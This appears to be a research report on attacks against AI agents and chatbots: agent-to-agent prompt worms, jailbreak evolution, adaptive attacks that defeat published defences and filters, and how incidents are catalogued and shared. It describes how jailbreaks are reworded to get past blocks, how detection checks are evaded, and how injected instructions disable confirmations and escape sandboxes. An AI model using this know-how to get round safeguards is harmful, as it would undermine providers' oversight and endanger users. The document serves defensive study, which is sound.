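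The *AgentWorm* results suggest that an attack can spread from agent to agent by itself. The attack used fixed templates and succeeded 63% of the time on average across the five models. If each agent had three contacts and the models were equally common, R would be about 1.9. If every agent ran the most resistant model, R would still be 1.2. The study reports success separately for each model, so the estimate of 1.9 assumes that a payload sent by an agent running one model works equally well on agents running another.

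*Mind Viruses* gives more support to using a variety of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the payloads even when they were in its instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If half the agents in the single-model example switched to a model that never became infected, R would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. If all of them switched, R would fall to zero, so the benefit comes from the second model's resistance. Variety is mainly useful when nobody knows in advance which model will resist the next attack.

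Adding a less resistant model can help an attack spread, because attacks developed on resistant models often work better on less resistant ones. If a payload succeeded 50% of the time on a resistant model and 70% on a less resistant one, replacing half the resistant agents with less resistant ones would raise R from 1.5 to 1.8.

*Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (2026) finds a related effect in a general model of disease. Differences between individuals can make it easier for an infection to take hold but reduce the share of the population it eventually infects. A plausible reason is that the most susceptible individuals keep the infection going while the most resistant rarely catch it.

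Running agents on different harnesses may also protect a network, at least against an unchanged payload. Zhang and colleagues' original method did not work on Hermes Agent, which loads plug-in instructions only when needed. But a version adapted to Hermes succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the plug-in attack on OpenClaw. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent frameworks through the files they store. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses a language model to devise a new attack for each computer it reaches, so a low transfer rate would not necessarily stop it.

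None of these experiments measured how much a mixture of models slows a self-spreading prompt. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect an idea to be less likely to survive intact in a mixed population, but they did not test this. Researchers could rerun the 30-assistant simulations with the assistants split equally between two models, using one payload developed on a single model and another developed on both. If only the single-model payload died out, mixing models would protect against attackers who had not prepared for it.

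### Breaking the chain

Defenders can lower R without changing models. In the single-model example, a filter that stopped 40% of successful transmissions would reduce R from 1.5 to 0.9, the same effect as adding the second model. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that checked memories for instructions from someone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that looked like instructions. Clearing an assistant's memory is not enough, because a document still in circulation can infect it again.

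Blocking harmful commands does not necessarily stop the spread. When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands OpenClaw could run, none of the harmful ones succeeded, but agents still passed on the payload in 70% of trials, down from 76% without the restriction. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox that discarded file changes stopped the attack, because the payload could no longer reach the startup instructions. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files the researchers could analyse had this sandbox switched on.

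Studies differ on how much a written warning helps. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even to payloads developed against the warning. Zhang and colleagues' strictest warning, which told agents not to change their own configuration files on instructions from outsiders, reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. The models and attacks differed, and Zhang and colleagues' attack could place its instructions in the same file as the warning. Agents often gave the warning and the attacker's instructions equal authority and followed whichever was more specific, usually the attacker's.

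## How do attack techniques change when defenders respond?

When defenders block an attack, attackers usually reword it or combine it with other techniques until it works again. In 2025, researchers designed attacks against 12 published defences and got past all of them, most of them more than 90% of the time. But old jailbreaks tend to work less well on newer models, and a filter trained on one example of a technique can stop most copies of it. Defences therefore rarely end a technique, but they can make it much harder to reuse. How much that helps depends largely on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails.

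### The life of a jailbreak in 2023

The best-documented example of the cycle comes from ChatGPT's first year. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and other sources. It identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks and sorted them by wording into 131 families.

The family of jailbreaks that gave the study its name told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. It appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Jailbreaks usually reached websites 23 days after Reddit or Discord. Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 prompts over 250 days and moved them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's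 Bard.

About nine in ten families stayed small and lasted 42 days on average, while the large ones lasted 208 days. To avoid attention, members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their prompts publicly. The prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit, so a defender who watched only Reddit would have missed them until then.

Shen and colleagues then tested the 11 largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5.

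| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain request | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

On the November version, a forbidden request was much less likely to succeed with a jailbreak than without one. The model refused to add one and one when the question came with a jailbreak that had stopped working. It was apparently reacting to the wording of the jailbreaks rather than to harm in the request, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

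Such a block is easy to evade. Small changes of wording raised the best jailbreak's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and the average from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%. It took between seven and ten rewordings on average to exceed a jailbreak's success rate under the block. But the average success rate recovered only about half of what it had lost since March, so the block still gave some protection against reworded jailbreaks.

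Attackers also combined techniques. A month after the first "Do Anything Now" prompt, a second large family added several other kinds of deception to the role-play, and its prompts were more than twice as long. Jailbreak prompts in general grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in the three months when OpenAI released updated models. The extra length may not have helped, since Shen and colleagues found no significant correlation between a prompt's length and its success.

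Combining techniques is still common. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. The jailbreaks range from single tricks to combinations of several strategies, and 19 involve ciphers. In attacks on agents, a jailbreak can be one stage of a longer operation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes attacks in which an injected instruction first puts the attacker's text in the model's input, and a jailbreak then removes the model's constraints so that later stages can proceed.

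### Do attacks keep getting more sophisticated?

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, found no sign that jailbreaks had grown steadily more complex, as we would expect if every patch led to a cleverer attack. They studied 2.2 million real conversations with chatbots and measured complexity in a dozen ways, such as how varied the vocabulary and how predictable the text was. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities that specialise in them.

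For changes over time, the researchers relied on WildChat, the largest of their six datasets with dates over a long period. Users' messages stayed about equally complex and equally toxic, but the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers measured the change with Cliff's delta,

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y),

where X is the toxicity of a random answer from after the change and Y that of a random answer from before. The value was −0.217. Ignoring ties, this means that the later answer was the less toxic of the two about 61% of the time. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates of the underlying models and conclude that attackers and defenders are not in an endless arms race.

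Their definition of a jailbreak weakens that conclusion. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier found both the user's and the chatbot's messages toxic. This would include an exchange of insults but might miss a polite request for malicious software. The study is therefore better evidence about everyday misuse than about skilled attackers. Creo and colleagues also warn that researchers could publish more sophisticated jailbreaks for ordinary users to copy.

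Attacks can change enough to make a filter outdated even if they don't become more complex. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on jailbreaks from the first month of a ten-month period in 2023 and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

With the threshold set to wrongly flag one harmless prompt in a thousand, a detector retrained every week on its own unchecked labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while one that was never retrained caught 95.8%. Weekly retraining worked because jailbreaks changed slowly and the detector started with a full month of human labels. When it started with one week of labels and was retrained monthly, it did barely better than a detector that was never retrained.

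The real pace of change may have been faster than the dataset shows. The researchers drew about three-quarters of its jailbreaks from only 76 prompts on one website, sampling them repeatedly according to users' votes. The data therefore partly reflect which known jailbreaks were popular. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 older jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models. The methods generally worked less often on each newer model, most clearly within a model family. However, larger models could be more vulnerable to elaborate jailbreaks because they were better at following complicated instructions.

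### Adaptive attacks on published defences

None of these studies shows how well a defence works against an attacker who is specifically trying to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked them using search programs, models trained to write attacks, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

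The table gives examples of each of the four kinds of defence.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | The prompt marks trusted text or repeats the user's task | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate filter looks for attacks | – | Over 90% |
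| PIGuard | A separate filter looks for attacks | – | 71% |
| MELON | A hidden second run checks the agent's actions | – | 76–95% |

Each kind of defense failed for a different reason. Repeating the user's task did not help when an attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step in that task. Training models on known attacks did not teach them to resist new ones. Filters missed attacks that read like ordinary office messages, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless messages.

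MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the data, not the user. Attacks that used no knowledge of this check succeeded 76% of the time. When the search program was given details of the check, it found attacks that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

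On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario. This compares one program with the combined results of many people, so it does not show that a typical person would beat the program.

These results explain why a fixed test set can be misleading. The test measures how often payloads that worked on some earlier system succeed, but an attacker can write new ones and needs only one that works. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 known payloads. Its measured attack success rate is 1%, but the test gives almost no evidence about whether the filter would block a new payload written by someone who has studied it. If the filter's developers trained it on similar payloads, the low rate may show only that it has learned to recognise them. Fixed tests are still useful for finding weak defences, since a defence that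 fails against old attacks will fail against new ones too.

Nasr and colleagues point out that the failure of a determined adaptive attack does not prove that a defence is secure. They gave the attacker large computing budgets and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. They wanted to find out whether anyone could break each defence, not how much time or money it would take.

### How automated search shortens the cycle

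In 2023 people reworded jailbreaks by hand and learned from comments and votes which versions worked. A program can now write a variant, test it, and immediately use the result to write the next one. Xu and colleagues list methods in which one language model writes attacks on another among the three dominant types of jailbreak research since 2023. Many of these methods can produce more than 100 different prompts for a single harmful request. A patch that blocks one wording may therefore fail against the program's next attempt.

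An attacker can improve a jailbreak prompt by learning only whether a filter flagged each query, according to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026). Most filters judge each query separately, so they don't detect when someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt. One proposed remedy groups similar queries and has a second model read each group as a whole. The paper argues that this won't prevent iterative jailbreaking. The remedy relies on the attacker's queries resembling one another, so an attacker who knows this has an incentive to vary them.

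However, Nasr and colleagues describe existing programs that automatically search for attacks as slow, expensive and often worse than human experts. Xu and colleagues write that many jailbreaks still follow patterns that people designed and reuse the same structures, which makes them easier to detect. Defenders can exploit this repetition and automate their own responses too.

### Can one observed attack protect other systems?

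*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind as soon as they see it, instead of trying to build a defence that nobody can break. In this method, when a developer notices a successful jailbreak, a language model writes variants of it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each attack strategy. The developer then trains a filter on these variants together with harmless prompts.

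The researchers tested this with six attack strategies on GPT-4o and two small open models. After the filter had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the strategies, such as one that used a different cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15. A strategy that had worked half the time would now work about 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and 3.2% in its altered form. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

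Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter learned only from the observed examples, and 1.3% of the time when it also had generated variants of them. Other ways of using the examples generalised less well. For instance, rules that search for particular text patterns blocked familiar attacks almost as well as the best filter but did much worse on altered ones.

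Such a filter reads prompts and needs no access to the model, so in principle one company could train a filter on an attack another company had seen. The study does not test this directly, because it measures later attacks on the same system. The jailbreak vector experiment described earlier gives some further support, since correcting for one type of jailbreak also weakened others, but it also covered only a single model.

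Peng and colleagues' altered attacks were variations on strategies that the filter had already seen. A detector can miss most attacks when the technique itself is new. Piet and colleagues' detector, which they retrained weekly, caught nearly all the human-written jailbreaks in their data but only 10% of successful attacks from one automated method and 14% from another. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the widely used filter LlamaGuard was likewise 20 to 60% less successful at blocking jailbreaks that were missing from its training data.

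Later work has therefore focused on detecting unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* detects prompts that lie far from anything in the filter's training data and uses them to update the filter. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a stream of attacks could have come from any known source. If the new source is clearly different from all the known ones, the chance of missing it shrinks exponentially with the number of prompts tested. Such a test can show that a new technique is in use, but defenders still have to work out how to block it.

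Piet and colleagues detect jailbreaks by testing what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, their monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time. If the model then gives at least five different kinds of harmful answer, the rest of the prompt is probably a reusable jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful automated attacks that the detector had mostly missed. However, it can react only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so the first user of a new jailbreak may still receive one.

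### Screening prompts with small draft models

The draft-model safeguard from Cai and colleagues, mentioned at the start of the report, might catch a new jailbreak before the main model answers. The draft models have about 125 or 135 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the largest models they protect. If ℓᵢ is 1 for an unsafe draft and 0 for a safe one, the system blocks a prompt with b drafts when

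(1/b) · Σ ℓᵢ > τ.

In the main tests b was 20 and τ was 0.15, so four unsafe drafts were enough to block a prompt.

This can work even if the jailbreak does not transfer reliably. If it made the small model give an unsafe answer 30% of the time and the drafts were independent, at least four of the 20 drafts would be unsafe in about 89% of cases. If it worked on the small model only 10% of the time, that figure would drop to 13%. Harmless prompts almost never led to unsafe drafts. The system handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same share as an ordinary filter.

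The average reduction in missed attacks combines very different results for two kinds of jailbreak. Compared with a filter that reads only the prompt, the safeguard missed 57% fewer adversarial suffixes but only 7.7% fewer jailbreaks written in more natural language. The suffixes also transferred better, with success rates of up to 88% on the smallest models, whereas most rates for the other kind were below 20%.

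The safeguard was also much faster than waiting for the main model's full answer and checking that. It took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while checking the finished answer took more than five minutes with one of the models in the researchers' set-up.

Cai and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that one would be difficult because the attacker would need a prompt that works on the large model but not on the small one, and the two models split text into different tokens. This mismatch is an obstacle for programs that optimise a prompt token by token on both models at once, but it would matter much less to the human participants and text-based search programs in Nasr and colleagues' study, which did not depend on tokens.

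Some jailbreaks may also fail on the small draft model because they work only on models capable enough to decode or follow them, as with the unfamiliar ciphers that stronger reasoning models can read. The draft model would probably answer such a prompt with harmless nonsense, and the safeguard would let the prompt through. This gap in ability between the draft and main models is likely to matter more as main models improve.

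### Is defence worthwhile if attackers always adapt?

Nasr and colleagues provide the best evidence that attackers can always adapt. Peng and colleagues also note that attackers publicly broke one of the strongest defences of 2024 within hours of its release, and that a decade of work to protect image classifiers had brought little progress.

The argument that defence works rests on how attacks fare when nobody adapts them. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) presents a new jailbreak. Its developers tested it on several leading models in May 2026, reported it to the companies concerned, and later retried it on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Older jailbreaks no longer worked on that model, or OpenAI's filters stopped them before they reached it. The new jailbreak was much weaker than in May but still worked some of the time. The test cannot separate the effect of the new model from that of the warning,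 and the researchers had less reason to optimise the older attacks than their own. Still, the results suggest that in 2026 a published jailbreak could become much less effective within months but still sometimes work.

Attacks written by ordinary people also seem to fail most of the time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected injected instructions from real web pages and tried them on models of various sizes. They worked in 4.2% of trials on small models and in 0.6% on closed commercial ones. These low rates may be partly due to crude writing rather than good defences, since skilled attackers did far better in the competitions described earlier.

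The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nasr and colleagues ask whether an attacker with plenty of time and money can succeed, while the case for defence is about how many attackers have to spend that time and money. A simple model connects them. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker's account closed. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

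p / (p + (1 − p) · d).

The rows below use the earlier example of a strategy that works half the time before a rapid response. Afterwards, it works 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and 3.2% of the time in an altered form.

| Chance per attempt | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 3.2% | 100% | 77% | 25% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 17% | 2% |

If failed attempts have no consequences, the filter only delays the attacker. If one failure in ten leads to a closed account, someone who reuses the familiar attack would need about 50 accounts on average to succeed once, and someone who has altered it would need about four. The same filter can therefore be almost useless or very effective, depending on whether the provider notices failed attacks and acts on them. This calculation leaves out what attackers learn from each failure or from practising on open models, which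 would raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, over time.

The evidence favours defence for company-run services, where most misuse comes from people copying known attacks and a single success does limited damage. The evidence is much weaker for models that anyone can download, because users can remove an outside filter and nobody can close their accounts. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response may not be enough when one harmful answer could cause serious damage, since the developer has to see an attack succeed before blocking it. An agent that holds a company's secret keys poses a similar problem, because the attacker already has the keys by the time the developer has trained a filter on the first successful attack.

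## How do defenders find, record and share attacks today?

Defenders find attacks through competitions, bug bounties, decoy servers and companies' monitoring of their own services. They describe techniques with shared catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and track flaws in particular products with identifiers called CVE numbers. CVE numbers suit a flaw in one company's agent software, but not a jailbreak that sometimes works on models from many companies. Gold Eagle, a new US government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, does not handle jailbreaks.

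### What each source of evidence leaves out

Competitions give the most detailed data, because the organisers see every attempt, including failures. But the organisers choose the goals and models, and a few people may do most of the attacking, as they did in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws privately. The flaws it reveals depend on what the company counts as a flaw. GitHub first closed Aonan Guan's report on its coding agent as a known issue, and Anthropic rejected Wiz's report about approval dialogs that named the wrong file. Anyone who counted only accepted reports would have missed Wiz's and might have missed Guan's.

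A honeypot is a decoy server with no real users, so anyone who contacts it is probably scanning the internet or looking for something to attack. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis built one that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. They kept four copies online for 84 days, from June to September 2026, and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

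| Purpose of the request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which software or models the server runs | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Get a response from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of the prompts were sums and other trivial tasks, which a program can use to check that a model is working. Other requests were clearly hostile, including attempts to read password files, make the server mine cryptocurrency, and plant instructions that would make a model ask its users for money.

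Only 19 prompts asked for harmful material, such as instructions for making illegal drugs. This count may understate how many people want such material from open models, because a person who can install an "abliterated" model, whose weights someone has altered so that it no longer refuses, doesn't need a jailbreak. About 500 of the download requests were for these models.

The honeypot had no language model behind it, so Elzer and colleagues could not tell whether any of the prompts would have worked. They recorded no indirect prompt injection, but the honeypot was not an agent that read emails or web pages, so attackers had little opportunity to try it.

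The number of requests is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, about 22% of the total. The two simpler decoys, which gave fixed answers, received more than twice as many requests as the two more realistic ones, from about the same number of addresses. The researchers link this difference to programs that kept retrying.

Companies that run AI services can see attacks that no honeypot would attract, but mostly on their own products. For example, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample leaves out attackers Anthropic did not catch and those who used other companies' models.

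### Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them

Many reports of "AI attacks" are about hackers who use AI against ordinary computers. The November 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the misuse of Gemini and other companies' AI tools. Its best-known finding is a system that Google calls exploit_agent, which Otto (2026) describes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The system compares widely used software before and after each security update, identifies what the update fixed, and attacks servers that have not installed it. Google believes the system carried out the first cyberattack to run from start to finish without a human.

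Investigators found data suggesting that the targets were French websites. The finding matters for computer security but provides no evidence about whether an attack on one AI model works on another.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May issue covers both kinds of attack, under the headings "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target". Under the second, it reports that attackers were targeting the software around frontier models and had made no breakthrough against the models' core security. Some distributed malicious plug-ins for the agent OpenClaw. A criminal group also compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to many models, and the compromise could have exposed customers' access keys.

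The two headings overlap. Under "AI as a Tool", the same issue describes hackers who told Gemini a false story in which it was a security expert, to get its help looking for flaws in routers. Google calls this persona-driven jailbreaking. It was an attack on an AI system even though the hackers' final target was a router, so a reader who looked only under "AI as a Target" would miss it.

In February, Google (2026) had reported no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by the organised, often government-backed groups that it tracks. The report covers only what Google detected, and Google has a commercial interest in presenting its models as secure. It did see frequent attempts by private companies to extract models, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Google treats this as a form of corporate espionage, but the distillation experiments described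 earlier suggest that extraction could also help attacks transfer.

### How MITRE ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS is a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems or use AI in attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains it and also publishes ATT&CK, an older and larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

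ATLAS divides an attack into steps and describes each one at several levels. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at that step, such as getting into the system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A procedure is what one attacker actually did. For the LiteLLM attack, Google's May issue gives these entries:

| Level | Entry |
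|---|---|
| Tactic | Initial Access |
| Technique | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Sub-technique | AI Software (AML.T0010.001) |
| Procedure | The group used compromised packages and malicious pull requests |

ATLAS also contains case studies, which follow one incident through all its steps, and mitigations, which are defences linked to the techniques they address.

Two companies can use the shared numbers to compare incidents without first agreeing on vocabulary. OpenClaw's developers have also adopted the system and maintain a public draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, that organises the risks to their product in ATLAS terms.

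ATLAS techniques can be very broad. Google filed the false expert stories under LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). The same label covers both personas and ciphers, although the two differ greatly in how often they transfer.

An action can also appear under several tactics. When Elzer and colleagues sorted their honeypot data, they listed prompt injection under stealing credentials, exploring the system and collecting information. Adding up the entries under each tactic would therefore count some attacks more than once. Not every entry concerns an attack on AI. Of the 12 ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques in Google's May issue, only the supply-chain compromise and the jailbreak are clearly attacks on AI. Most of the others cover preparations such as opening accounts, or uses of AI such as generating deepfakes.

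### What the maturity label means

In September 2025 MITRE added a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in academic or other research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a security test or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

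These labels help defenders with limited time choose what to deal with first. They do not measure how often a technique succeeds or how many systems it works on. A technique can be labeled "realized" after one incident involving a single product, while a suffix that broke twenty models in a laboratory might be labeled only "feasible".

MITRE has also begun to update ATLAS more often. In 2024 it released three updates, in January, March and October. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE had moved to monthly releases by May 2026, and that a project with outside companies had helped to add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies.

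The project's 16 named contributors included banks, security companies and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Those three companies can see attacks on their own models that a bank would not. They may contribute to ATLAS in other ways, as Google does when it publishes findings with ATLAS numbers.

### From the OpenClaw incidents to recorded techniques

MITRE tried a faster process in early 2026, when researchers reported several security problems in OpenClaw within ten days. MITRE (2026) published its investigation on 9 February, 15 days after the first incident.

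| Date | What researchers found or demonstrated | Case study |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet, exposing keys for connected services | AML.CS0048 |
| 26 January | A plug-in with hidden instructions could run code on the user's computer | AML.CS0049 |
| 1 February | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer | AML.CS0050 |
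| 3 February | Hidden instructions in a web page could take lasting control of the agent | AML.CS0051 |

MITRE divided the incidents into steps and matched the steps to ATLAS techniques. The one-click attack, for example, combines three techniques from MITRE's table:

| Step | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens a malicious link | User Execution: Malicious Link | Execution |
| The page changes the agent's settings and turns off requests for confirmation | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Defense Evasion |
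| Commands run outside the sandbox | Escape to Host | Privilege Escalation |

MITRE then combined the four incidents in a graph to find the steps they shared, which included direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent use its tools, and changing its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these steps chokepoints. A defence at one chokepoint can stop all the attacks that pass through it.

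The chokepoint idea is sound, but the four incidents are weak evidence of which techniques attackers are most likely to use. All four came from security researchers, who tend to look for striking new flaws. Criminals may prefer simpler techniques. The evidence for malicious plug-ins is better, because Google's May issue reports that people were distributing real ones in early February.

MITRE reports seven new techniques from the OpenClaw investigation. Several others in its table were already in ATLAS, which had covered agent configuration changes and memory poisoning since September 2025. MITRE could reuse these entries for OpenClaw because they record techniques instead of payloads and so don't depend on any one product.

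Defenders learned less from the investigation about what to do. For prompt injection, MITRE recommended filters and limits on the tools an agent can use after reading untrusted data. But for all three techniques in the one-click attack, it listed the mitigation as still under investigation.

### How OWASP's list and NIST's taxonomy differ from ATLAS

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. The 2026 list includes prompt injection, the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. Elzer and colleagues saw attempts to exploit nine of the ten, although their decoy did not contain a model. Developers can use the list to decide what to check, but its categories are too broad for tracking how one attack spreads.

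*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy that NIST released on 9 November, defines terms for people who write standards. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's knowledge matters particularly for transfer, since someone without the target's weights may have to develop the attack on another model.

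In December 2025, instructions hidden in an issue made an agent in Google's Gemini CLI pipeline publish secret keys. This attack shows how the systems differ.

| System | Main purpose | A suitable entry for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's top ten | Help developers decide which risks to address | Prompt injection, with excessive agency |
| NIST's taxonomy | Give standards a common vocabulary | Indirect prompt injection that leaks private data |
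| ATLAS | Describe what attackers do, step by step | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration through an agent's tool |
| CVE | Identify a flaw in a product so that users can fix it | The product's unsafe default, if its maker accepts that it is a flaw |

The four entries are compatible, and a defender may need all of them.

### Why CVE numbers fit software better than model behaviour

A CVE number identifies a flaw in a product and usually comes with a list of affected versions. An administrator can then check whether their company runs one of those versions and whether a newer version fixes the flaw. OpenClaw's one-click flaw, for instance, is CVE-2026-25253.

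A flaw in a harness usually suits this system because someone maintains the code, a given version either contains the flaw or doesn't, and an update can remove it. Even when one attack works on many products, as GitSpawn did on seven coding agents, each vendor has to fix its own code, so each flaw can have its own number.

It can be hard to say which models a jailbreak affects. Suppose one succeeds on 60% of attempts on Ash, 20% on Birch and 2% on Cedar. A threshold of 5% would count Cedar as unaffected, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts on it would still have an 87% chance of at least one success. The three rates could also change with the judge used to decide whether an attempt succeeded.

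Recording a fixed version is also difficult because a provider can change a model or its filters without telling users, as researchers suspect OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 in late 2023. The provider might block the reported wording but leave the technique usable in another form. An entry marked "fixed" would then mislead readers into thinking the technique no longer works, when only the reported wording has been blocked.

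Indirect prompt injection falls between these cases because it often needs both a model that follows the hidden instruction and a harness that allows the harmful action. The vendor can fix the harness and give that flaw a vulnerability number, but the model still tends to follow such instructions. That tendency may be just as strong in another company's product that uses the same model.

Defenders could still give each shared jailbreak an identifier that serves only as a name. Companies could then tell whether they were discussing the same attack, without implying that anyone had fixed it. ATLAS already numbers techniques this way, but its entries are broad categories such as "LLM Jailbreak".

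### Telling several companies at once

In ordinary disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after the vendor has had time to fix it. When a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can contact all of them and agree on a publication date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long done this for software.

In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. One used nested fictional scenarios, and the other used questions about how the model should not reply. CERT/CC called them signs of a systemic weakness, which fits the evidence that attacks in ordinary language often transfer.

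A list of the services affected by a jailbreak can alert companies to a shared problem, but it does not show how often the jailbreak works on each service, so each company still has to test its own products.

Coordination can help even when nobody can fully fix the models. If every company received an example of a jailbreak before it was published, each could train a rapid-response filter on it before other people copied the attack.

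Finders can also report an attack directly to each company, as Wiz did with the makers of six coding assistants. Others withhold the details, as the finder of another jailbreak did in July 2026 after saying that it worked on all major models. Withholding an attack protects the public from copycats, but the result remains a claim until a company or an independent tester confirms it. A finder who does not want to publish a payload could give it to a trusted tester, who could publish its success rate on each model. This would show how widely the attack transfers without revealing the attack itself.

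### Who shares information with whom

In September 2024, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up a private channel for trusted contributors to submit and receive anonymised reports of AI incidents (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024). Anonymity makes it easier for a company to admit that an attack succeeded. But if a report hides the product as well as the victim, the recipient may not be able to tell whether the attack has reached a new kind of system.

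In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a playbook to help companies voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would circulate AI security warnings among operators of critical infrastructure.

Gold Eagle, by contrast, is a clearinghouse that helps government and industry cope with the large number of software flaws that AI models now find, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. It checks reports, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws need fixing first. It then informs vendors through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon.

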